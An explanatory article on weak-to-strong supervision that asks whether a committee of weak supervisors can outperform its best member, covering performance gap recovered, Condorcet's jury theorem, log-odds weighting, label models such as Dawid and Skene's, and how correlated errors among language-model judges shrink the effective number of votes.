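# Whether several weak supervisors together can supervise better than the best of them

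## What the question asks and how weak-to-strong training works

Weak-to-strong supervision means using people or models to train or judge an AI system that is better at the task than they are. Suppose a company wants a large language model to mark exam answers as right or wrong, and nobody has the answer key. Three small models read each question and a proposed answer, and each labels the answer correct or incorrect. On one question, two of them label the answer correct and the third labels it incorrect. The large model will learn from a single label per question, so the company needs a rule for combining the three labels. It can use the majority label, give some models more weight than others, or use only the label from the model that seems best.

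A *weak supervisor* is a person or model that labels or scores work and is less capable at the task than the model it supervises. In this case, each small model is a weak supervisor and the large model is the *student*. A *committee* is a group of weak supervisors whose judgements are combined into one. Its members can be of different kinds. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) mentions models of different sizes, hand-written rules, language models acting as judges, and human experts. *Correct labels* are the true answers, as opposed to the supervisors' opinions.

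People may end up in the same position as the small models. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, starts from the premise that people cannot reliably judge an AI system's behaviour in every situation it might meet. For instance, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a million lines of intricate code follow the instructions or are safe to run. Adding reviewers is an obvious response, and the question is when this gives better supervision than the best reviewer alone.

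### The weak-to-strong experiment

A direct test would need a model more capable than people and a way to grade it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a substitute in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large model, the student, stands in for the more capable system. The OpenAI team had the correct labels throughout but kept them from the student. The procedure has four steps.

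1. The researchers take a small pretrained model, one that has learned from a large body of text but not yet from the task at hand, and fine-tune it (train it further) on correct labels for half of the dataset. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels the other half, which it has not seen. On yes-or-no tasks its labels are probabilities, so a hesitant yes might be 0.6.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels alone. This model is the student.
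4. They fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*, a measure of how well the large model can do the task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

All three models then answer the same test questions, and the researchers score the answers against correct labels. This setup is still used, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), for example, uses separate sets of 4,000 examples for the ceiling, the weak labels and the test.

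*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the student ends up more accurate than the model that labelled its training data. This outcome was not obvious beforehand, because training pushes the student to reproduce its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. But a large pretrained model may already distinguish good answers from bad ones internally, in which case the weak labels only have to indicate which distinction to use.

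The standard measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the fraction by which weak supervision closes the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling.

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 72% and the ceiling model on 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, and PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones.

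Because PGR is a ratio, a student can have higher accuracy than another but a lower PGR. In an image-recognition experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two newer systems. The first reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. The second reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 41.5%. The ratio also becomes erratic when the supervisor's accuracy is very close to the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports values of 1537.5% and −1315.4%. If a supervisor scores 70.0% and the ceiling model 70.1%, a student at 71.5% has a PGR of 1500% for a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

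With a committee, the weak baseline could be either the accuracy of the combined labels or that of the best member. Suppose again that the student is 72% accurate and the ceiling is 80%. If the committee's combined labels are 60% accurate and its best member is 66% accurate, PGR is 0.6 measured from the committee but 6/14, or about 0.43, measured from the best member. A bad way of combining votes lowers the committee baseline, which raises PGR for the same student accuracy. Comparisons between committees therefore need the accuracies as well as PGR.

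The first step uses some correct labels, and a developer who has them could skip the weak supervisor and train the large model on them directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares the two approaches with a second ratio, the error of the directly trained model divided by the error of the student. When that ratio is below 1, direct training produced the more accurate model.

### What Burns and colleagues found in 2023

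The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had roughly ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The tasks were 22 language datasets recast as yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score well on it. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to how companies shape their systems' behaviour.

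Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, although the median was about 25% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. In chess, recovery could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. It fell towards zero with the smallest supervisors, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. On reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human judgements would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

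They also tried to improve on plain imitation. The most successful change, for the language tasks, was to let the student disagree with its supervisor when it was confident. In place of the weak label, the student trains towards a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{weak label} + \alpha\cdot\text{student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1}$$

The training target is a weighted average of the weak supervisor's label and the student's own answer, with weight α on the student's answer. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training. If the weak label is 0.3, which leans towards no, and the student's answer is yes, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards yes. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or did harm when the two models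 were close in size.

No method worked across all three kinds of task. In chess, it helped to train a series of models, each on labels from a slightly smaller one, but this brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any preference labels, raised PGR by some 10 to 20 points.

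Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Under plain imitation, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if it repeated some errors. Larger students repeated fewer. To test how much the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors with matched accuracy for a set of science questions. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, it barely improved on the supervisor. When the mistakes were random flips, which no student can predict, it became far more accurate than its labels. A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how much it helps a student. This matters for committees because combining supervisors can change the kind of mistakes in the labels as well as their number.

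Using models in place of people has weaknesses, and the two that Burns and colleagues discuss most both make the results look too good. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. The large models had also read a lot of human text about the tasks, which may have made their knowledge easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a talk by Collin Burns, an audience member raised a third difficulty by asking how anyone would know that the student had generalized as intended if nobody could measure its accuracy. Burns agreed that accuracy can't be measured in the real problem. He suggested that researchers might learn to estimate reliability without labels, but said this was mostly future work.

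Results on preference data have since improved considerably. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, produced no gain distinguishable from noise when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The 0.97 also depended on indirect access to the correct labels. The agents never saw these labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that used the labels to score them, and they kept what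 scored well, a search that a developer without correct labels could not run.

A student's advantage may also hold only on questions like those it trained on. Le and colleagues trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. One student beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on the dataset it trained on but scored 2.61 points below the supervisor on another, even though its training method was designed to help with this problem.

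### Three standards for a committee

With several supervisors, "better supervision" can mean at least three things. Li and Cai, who study students trained on weighted mixtures of weak labels, ask whether the student beats the committee's own labels, whether it beats the best single supervisor, and whether it matches a student trained on correct labels. But a student can beat the best supervisor simply by outgrowing its labels, however little the other members added. A test of what the committee contributes has to compare labels with labels, or students with students. With that change, the three standards are:

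- The student beats the committee's own labels. This is weak-to-strong generalization with the committee in the supervisor's place.
- The committee beats its best single member: its labels are more accurate than that member's labels, or its student is more accurate than that member's student.
- The student matches one trained on correct labels, which is a PGR of 1.

Meeting one standard does not guarantee another. The invented figures below give accuracies on the same test questions for three different committees of three.

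| Committee | Best member | Committee's labels | Student of best member | Student of committee | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members share their mistakes | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 90% |
| Members err on different questions | 70% | 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Student overcomes either set of labels | 70% | 65% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the top row, one member gets eight questions in ten right. The other two get six right and make the same four mistakes. The first member answers those four questions correctly but is outvoted, so the majority is right on only six. The student trained on the committee's labels scores ten points higher than the labels themselves, which meets the first standard, but the company would have done better to use the first member alone.

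In the middle row, each member misses three questions in ten, and no two miss the same one. The majority is always right, so its student trains on correct labels and reaches the ceiling. The committee meets the second and third standards but fails the first, because its student is less accurate than the labels it learned from. The committee in the bottom row meets the first and third standards but fails the second, because the best member's student also reaches the ceiling. This committee's labels are less accurate than that member's. A committee can also meet the second standard and miss the third, for example if its student scores 80%, the best member's student 76% and the ceiling model 90%.

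The question in the title concerns the second standard, which isolates what the additional supervisors contribute. Meeting the first standard shows that the student outperformed its labels, but it might also have done so with one supervisor. The second standard is demanding in one respect, because researchers with an answer key can identify the best member and the company in the exam case cannot. A committee that only equals its best member may still be useful to someone who cannot tell which member is best, but that is a weaker claim than saying it supervises better.

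### Three uses of a committee

In the exam case, a committee produces training labels. The members' judgements are used only to train the student, which may repeat their errors or drop them. The student's accuracy is what matters, and label accuracy predicts it only imperfectly.

A committee can also score a stronger model's finished answers, or choose the best of several. For example, three small models might each grade ten candidate proofs, and the developer would keep the proof with the highest average grade. If the developer stops there, no student is trained on the grades, and errors in the average grades directly affect which proof is kept.

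The last use is to build the committee by training new members to correct the mistakes of old ones. Boosting methods do this by finding the questions that the existing members get wrong, training another model with extra weight on those questions, and adding it to the vote. This requires knowing, at least roughly, which answers were wrong, which the company doesn't know because it has no answer key.

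## Voting among supervisors whose errors are independent

The usual argument for a committee is that its members' mistakes cancel out. If three models misjudge different exam answers, two of them will often be right when the third is wrong. How well this works depends on how their mistakes are related, and the simplest theories assume they are independent.

The exact assumption is *conditional independence*: to someone who already knows the correct answer, one supervisor's vote gives no information about another's. Let Y be the correct answer to a randomly chosen question, and let V₁ and V₂ be two supervisors' votes on it. In the form used by Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, the condition is

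$$\Pr(V_1=a,\;V_2=b \mid Y)=\Pr(V_1=a\mid Y)\cdot\Pr(V_2=b\mid Y)$$

for all possible votes a and b and for either value of Y. In a larger committee, the probability of the whole pattern of votes has to factor in the same way.

Supervisors whose errors are independent can still agree often, because both tend to be right. Two supervisors who are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. Independence requires that the second supervisor be wrong 30% of the time whether the first is right or wrong.

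Keeping the supervisors apart does not guarantee that their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who vote in secret may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts, which makes their errors coincide.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the founding result in 1785. Condorcet's theorem applies when an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's probability of being right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1.

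With three voters at 70%, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3=0.343+0.441=0.784$$

With nine voters the figure is about 90%.

To see why larger committees do better, suppose that two people join a committee of 2m + 1. They can change the outcome only if the existing members are split by a single vote and both newcomers vote against the narrow majority. Sometimes this corrects a wrong decision and sometimes it spoils a right one. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in accuracy:

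$$\binom{2m+1}{m+1}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

This change is positive whenever p is above one half. For p = 0.7 and a committee that grows from one member to three, it equals 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084, so accuracy rises from 70% to 78.4%. The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. In a very large committee, the share of correct votes is almost certain to be close to p, and so above one half.

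When equally accurate voters are each right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. For example, if three voters are each right 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 21.6% of the time.

Kohli (2026) observes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that developers who use panels of AI models as judges often rely on this reasoning. But the theorem assumes that all voters are equally accurate and that every question is equally hard for them. Dropping either assumption can remove the committee's advantage, even if the votes on each question remain independent.

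### Members of unequal accuracy

In a committee with one member who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right if the best member and at least two others are right, or if the best member is wrong and at least three others are right. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.8208 + 0.1 × 0.4752, or about 79%, which is about 11 percentage points lower than the best member's accuracy alone. A simple majority vote would need about 40 independent members who are each right 60% of the time to match the best member.

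A better rule gives more weight to better members, and probability theory determines how much. Suppose the best member votes yes and the other four vote no. If the correct answer is yes, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4⁴, or 0.023. If it is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6⁴, or 0.013. When yes and no are equally common to begin with, yes is therefore the better choice. For any committee with independent errors, the ratio of the two probabilities is

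$$\frac{\Pr(\text{votes}\mid\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{votes}\mid\text{no})}=\prod_{i\text{ votes yes}}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{j\text{ votes no}}\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The committee adds member i's *log-odds weight*, log(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)), to the total for a yes vote, subtracts it for a no vote, and chooses yes if the total is positive. A member who is right 50% of the time has a weight of zero. A member who is right 30% of the time has a negative weight, because the opposite of that member's vote is right 70% of the time.

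Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that no rule is more accurate than the log-odds rule under these assumptions. Berend and Kontorovich give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). Any set of votes can arise in two ways. Either the correct answer is yes and the members who voted yes are right, or the correct answer is no and the members who voted no are right. Any rule gets one of these cases right and the other wrong, and the log-odds rule always picks the more probable one. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses the same pairing argument.

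In the committee of five, the best member's vote has a weight of log 9, or 2.20, and each of the others has a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41. The other four have a combined weight of only 1.62, so they can never outvote the best member. The optimal committee therefore repeats the best member's votes and is right 90% of the time. If there were six members at 60% instead of four, they could outvote the best member when they all agreed, but the committee's accuracy would rise only to 90.1%.

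The optimal rule can never do worse than the best member, since always following that member is one of the available rules. It does better only if the others sometimes have enough combined weight to overrule the best member and are right to do so. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives an example with five members, two weighted 1/3 each and three weighted 1/9 each. If the first two are right 90% of the time and the other three 60%, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, again less than the best member, while the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The two strong members decide the outcome when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they disagree. Log-odds weights give the same decisions here, so the weights need not be exact as long as the same groups of members win.

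Berend and Kontorovich also show how the error of an optimally weighted committee depends on its members. They define

$$\Phi=\sum_i\left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and prove that the probability of a wrong decision is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$. The error of a growing committee goes to zero only if Φ grows without limit. Members at 60% each add about 0.04, so enough of them will eventually make the committee reliable. If each new member is closer to one half than the last, Φ may stop growing and some error will remain however many join.

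### Questions of unequal difficulty

Suppose that all members are equally accurate but some questions are misleading. Each member is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the questions and only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth. On any given question, the members' errors are independent. Average accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, the same as in the jury-theorem example. The table compares this mixture with two other ways of reaching an average of 70%.

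| Number of voters | 70% on every question | 80% on four fifths, 30% on the rest | Always right on 70%, always wrong on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% | 70% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.4% | 70% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 80.7% | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 80.0% | 70% |

In the middle column, accuracy peaks at 80.7% with 13 voters and then falls back towards 80%. Adding voters makes the majority more reliable on the easy questions and less reliable on the misleading ones. At first the gains outweigh the losses because there are more easy questions. But the majority gets close to always being right on the easy questions, where each voter is right 80% of the time, before it gets close to always being wrong on the misleading ones, where each voter is right 30% of the time. The losses therefore continue after the gains have nearly run out. Accuracy approaches 80% because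 a large enough committee gets almost every easy question right and almost every misleading one wrong.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this rise and fall in an actual model. They put the same multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 many times and took the most common answer. On a set of high-school physics questions, accuracy first rose and then declined as they collected more answers. When they split the questions by difficulty, accuracy rose steadily on the easy ones and fell steadily on the hard ones.

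Average accuracy is a poor guide to what voting will achieve. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) studies repeated answers from a single model, but the same mathematics applies to a committee of equally accurate members. With unlimited votes, the accuracy of the majority vote equals the share of questions on which a single vote is right more than half the time, plus half the share on which it is right exactly half the time.

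Liu also works out how much a developer can learn from two answers to each test question when the correct answers are known. Three votes are sure to beat one if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. The 80/30 mixture meets this condition, with frequencies of 34% and 13%. Liu's formulas place the accuracy of a three-vote majority there between 72.3% and 78.7%. For unlimited votes, however, the same test results are consistent with any accuracy from 50% to 100%, so a small pilot can justify going from one vote to three without showing whether a hundred would help.

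The 80/30 mixture breaks a different assumption of the jury theorem depending on whether we consider all questions together or a single misleading one. Over all questions, each member is right 70% of the time, which satisfies the competence assumption, but the errors are not independent. If one member is wrong, the question is more likely to be misleading, so the chance that another member is right drops from 70% to 57%. On a single misleading question, the errors are independent, but each member is right only 30% of the time, so the competence assumption fails.

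Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that this conflict is general. Defending independence requires holding fixed everything that could influence several voters at once, including the question and the evidence. But then competence has to hold for that particular question, which nobody can check without knowing the answer. If 90% of a large committee votes yes, its members are right about 90% of the time on this question if yes is correct, and about 10% of the time if it isn't.

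The theorem therefore needs competence on each question, not just a good average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker condition that preserves part of the result. Accuracy may fall below 50% on some questions, provided that at least as many questions have accuracy the same distance above 50%. Majority accuracy then rises with committee size but levels off below 100%. The 80/30 mixture fails this condition because a fifth of its questions have an accuracy of 30% and none has the matching 70%. If accuracy on those questions were 20% instead, the condition would hold. The members would be worse on average, but majority accuracy would rise steadily towards 80% without peaking first.

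For a company that wants training labels, the misleading questions are the main concern. A single supervisor labels 30% of them correctly, but a majority vote of nine labels only 10% correctly, and the errors become more uniform. Burns and colleagues found that students recover well from random mistakes but poorly from ones they can learn to reproduce, so a committee that is right more often overall could still do harm on these questions.

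### Estimating accuracy without correct labels

Setting log-odds weights requires knowing each member's accuracy. A developer with some correct labels could test each member, but a short test gives unreliable weights. A member who gets five out of five test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. For small tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight can give one very good member too little influence. A member who is 90% accurate gets a weight of 0.4, and members who are 60% accurate get 0.1 each, so five of the weaker members can outvote the best one even though the best one is more likely to be right.

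The company in the exam case has no correct labels, but it knows how often the models agree. Under conditional independence, the company can work out how accurate the models are from these agreement rates alone.

Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and suppose that each supervisor is equally accurate on questions whose answer is yes and on those whose answer is no. Let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 0 for a supervisor who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. For supervisors i and j, let mᵢⱼ be the average product of their votes, which is the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Multiplying both votes by the correct answer leaves their product unchanged, since Y² = 1. Independence then makes the average of the product equal to the product of the averages:

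$$m_{ij}=E[V_iV_j]=E[(V_iY)(V_jY)]=a_i\,a_j$$

One pair of supervisors gives one equation with two unknowns. Three supervisors give three equations with three unknowns, and Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, solve them directly:

$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

Suppose the first two supervisors agree on 62% of questions, the first and third on 56%, and the second and third on 54%. The moments are then 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The formula gives a₁ = √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6, and the formulas for the other two supervisors give 0.4 and 0.2. We can therefore calculate, without any correct labels, that the supervisors' accuracies are 80%, 70% and 60%.

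With these accuracies, the log-odds weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The first supervisor outweighs the other two together, so the weighted committee always follows it and is right 80% of the time, the same as its best member. A simple majority is right 78.8% of the time. The company could not have said beforehand which member was best, but it can now tell from the agreement rates.

Statisticians had worked on the problem much earlier, using another method. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records when the facts about the patient are unavailable. The method alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each person's accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, it works as follows.

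1. Guess the answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and calculate how often each supervisor matches them.
3. Use the resulting accuracies to calculate the probability that the answer to each question is yes, with better supervisors counting for more.
4. Repeat the second step with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and continue until the figures settle.

The full model gives each supervisor a separate error rate for each possible correct answer, so it can account for a supervisor who says yes too readily. In a simpler version with one accuracy per supervisor and plenty of questions, the first pass estimates the accuracies of the three supervisors above at 82%, 80% and 74%. All three estimates are too high because each supervisor's own vote helps form the majority. By the fifth pass they fall to 77%, 73% and 62%, and further passes bring them slowly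 to the true values.

Each pass of Dawid and Skene's method makes the observed votes more probable under the model, or at least no less probable, but Parisi and colleagues warn that the process often stops at a solution that is better only than nearby ones. A poor initial majority vote makes this more likely. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) therefore calculate a starting estimate directly from the pattern of votes before running the alternating steps, and prove that the combination learns at nearly the best possible rate. The gain over majority voting can be large. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a crowd, most of them spammers, in which majority voting keeps making errors however many workers take part, while the error of Dawid and Skene's method shrinks exponentially.

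Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, extended the idea from people to short programs. To find sentences that link a gene to a disease, for example, a user might write one program that consults a database and another that looks for the word "causes". Each program labels the sentences it applies to and abstains on the rest. A *label model* then estimates the programs' accuracies from how often they agree, and converts their votes into a probability for each sentence. The basic version assumes that the programs' votes are independent given the true label and that the two classes are equally common. A final model trains on the probabilities, so doubtful labels count for less than confident ones. In the committee setting, the weak supervisors replace the programs and the student replaces the final model. Developers can also use a label model to combine verifiers that check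 a stronger model's answers.

Ratner and colleagues proved that, with a fixed number of programs, the error falls with the amount of unlabelled data at the same rate as it would with correctly labelled data. One of their conditions, which fits poorly with weak-to-strong training, is that, given the programs' votes, the features that the final model sees contain no further information about the correct answer. If that were true of a committee and a student, the student could never be more accurate than the best combination of the votes, but weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student having information that the votes do not contain.

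### What the estimates depend on

Agreement rates cannot distinguish a good committee from one whose votes are all reversed. Supervisors who are right 20%, 30% and 40% of the time would agree exactly as often as supervisors who are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, because reversing every vote leaves all the agreements in place. Telling the two committees apart requires information or an assumption from outside the votes. Fu and colleagues assume that the supervisors are better than chance on average, and Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most of them are. This is reasonable for ordinary tasks, but less safe for questions chosen because they are beyond the supervisors' ability.

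The simple formula also fails if supervisors favour one answer. Three models that label every exam answer correct agree all the time, so the formula would put each of them at 100%, even if half the exam answers are wrong. Parisi and colleagues avoid this by using covariances, which subtract each supervisor's average vote before multiplying. The covariance of two supervisors is

$$q_{ij}=(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)(1-b^2)$$

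where π is the average of a supervisor's accuracy on yes questions and on no questions, and b is the share of yes questions minus the share of no questions. Models that always vote yes now have a covariance of zero. The factor 1 − b² is the same for every pair, so the supervisors can be ranked even when b is unknown, although their actual accuracies cannot be calculated without it.

Small samples also make the estimates less accurate, especially with very weak supervisors. With 1,000 questions, an agreement moment typically has an error of about 0.03. In the example with three supervisors, m₂₃ might be measured as 0.05 or 0.11 instead of 0.08. Even if the other two moments were exactly right, the estimate for the best supervisor would be 88% or 76% instead of 80%. Using more unlabelled questions reduces this error. Fu and colleagues also average the estimates from many different groups of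 three when the committee is large enough.

If the supervisors' errors are not conditionally independent, more unlabelled data will not correct the estimate of their accuracy. In the 80/30 mixture, the average moment for each pair of supervisors is 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.32. The formula gives √0.32, or 0.57, which corresponds to an accuracy of 78%, but the supervisors are right only 70% of the time. The estimate is too high because they tend to get the same misleading questions wrong, and the formula attributes the resulting agreement to accuracy. If all three were always wrong together on 30% of the questions and always right on the rest, they would never disagree and the estimate would be 100%.

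Developers can relax the independence assumption for errors they know are related. Ratner and colleagues let users declare that two programs are similar, or that one corrects another, and the label model then estimates how strong the relation is. This does not help with a mistake that the whole committee shares, and Li and Cai prove that disagreements among supervisors cannot reveal such a mistake. Estimation is also only part of the difficulty. When Kohli tested panels of current models, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-based weights closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting, even with access to the correct answers.

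## Shared errors and the number of votes that count

A *shared error* is a mistake that several supervisors make on the same question. If two of the company's three models accept the same wrong exam answer, the third cannot outvote them, even if it is the best. Independent supervisors share some errors by chance. For example, two that are each wrong on 30% of questions will both be wrong on 9%. Voting loses much of its value when supervisors are wrong together more often than chance would predict.

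The usual measure is the correlation between two supervisors' errors. If each is wrong with probability q, the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\Pr(\text{both wrong})-q^2}{q(1-q)}$$

The correlation between two supervisors' errors is 0 when the errors coincide only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when the supervisors are always wrong together. Two supervisors who are each wrong on 30% of questions, and both wrong on 17.4%, have an error correlation of 0.4.

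How often supervisors agree is a poor measure of how correlated their errors are, because it includes their agreement on correct answers. Two independent supervisors that are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of yes-or-no questions, while two that are each 70% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.4, agree on only 74.8%.

Difficulty can also make errors coincide. In the earlier 80/30 mixture of ordinary and misleading questions, for example, the members' errors have a correlation of 0.19 over all questions. Shared errors weaken a majority vote in the same way whether they come from difficulty or from a misconception the models all learned. The cause matters when the company looks for a remedy, because a new member might not have the misconception, but the same questions may well be hard for it too.

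### How many independent votes a committee is worth

Suppose a committee has k members with the same error rate q, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Let eᵢ be 1 if member i is wrong and 0 if not. The share of the committee that is wrong on a question is the average of these numbers. Its variance has k terms for the individual members and k(k−1) terms for the pairs:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac1k\sum_i e_i\right)=\frac{k\,q(1-q)+k(k-1)\,\rho\,q(1-q)}{k^2}=\frac{q(1-q)}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr]$$

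With n independent votes the variance would be q(1−q)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of votes*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

As the committee grows, the number of votes that count approaches 1/ρ, because adding members averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share.

| Correlation | 3 members | 9 members | 21 members | No limit |
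|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 21 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The derivation is for an average, so it applies most directly when supervisors give numerical scores and the committee averages them. A majority vote depends only on whether more than half the members are right, and the variance does not determine how often that happens. The two invented committees below each have three members who answer 1,000 questions. In both, every member is right 70% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.4, so both committees count as 1.7 votes.

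| Committee | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members err alone or all together | 448 | 378 | 0 | 174 | 82.6% |
| Members mostly err in pairs | 574 | 0 | 378 | 48 | 57.4% |

The majority is far more accurate than a single member in one committee and far less accurate in the other. In *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Kaniovski (2008) calculates the highest and lowest accuracy a majority can have, given its members' competence and the dependence between their votes. He also finds a family of voting patterns in which correlation does not affect the majority's accuracy.

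How accuracy changes with committee size also depends on where the correlation comes from. Suppose all members follow one common source on 40% of questions, judge the rest independently, and are right 70% of the time in both cases. The correlation is again 0.4, and a very large committee is right on 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 100% = 88% of questions. This illustrates a 1989 result that a single influential source can put an upper limit on a group's accuracy, however large the group becomes. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews that result.

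Negatively correlated errors help a committee. In the earlier committee whose three members each missed different questions, the correlation is −0.43, the formula gives 21 effective votes, and the majority is always right. *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp, 2003) found that majority voting gains most when all pairs of classifiers have the same negative dependence. But measured correlations between language models are mostly positive.

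### A panel of nine current judges

Kohli tested nine language models from seven developers as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. Kohli used 1,000 questions per dataset, drawn equally from those with low, medium and high disagreement among the annotators. In a fourth test, on RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two replies, and each pair had a fixed correct answer.

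On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same error correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Five judges provided 90% of the nine judges' equivalent in independent votes.

Kohli used a simulation to estimate how accurate the majority would be if the judges voted independently. Each simulated judge kept its own error rates for each correct label and each of three levels of human disagreement. The final column of the table gives the results.

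| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

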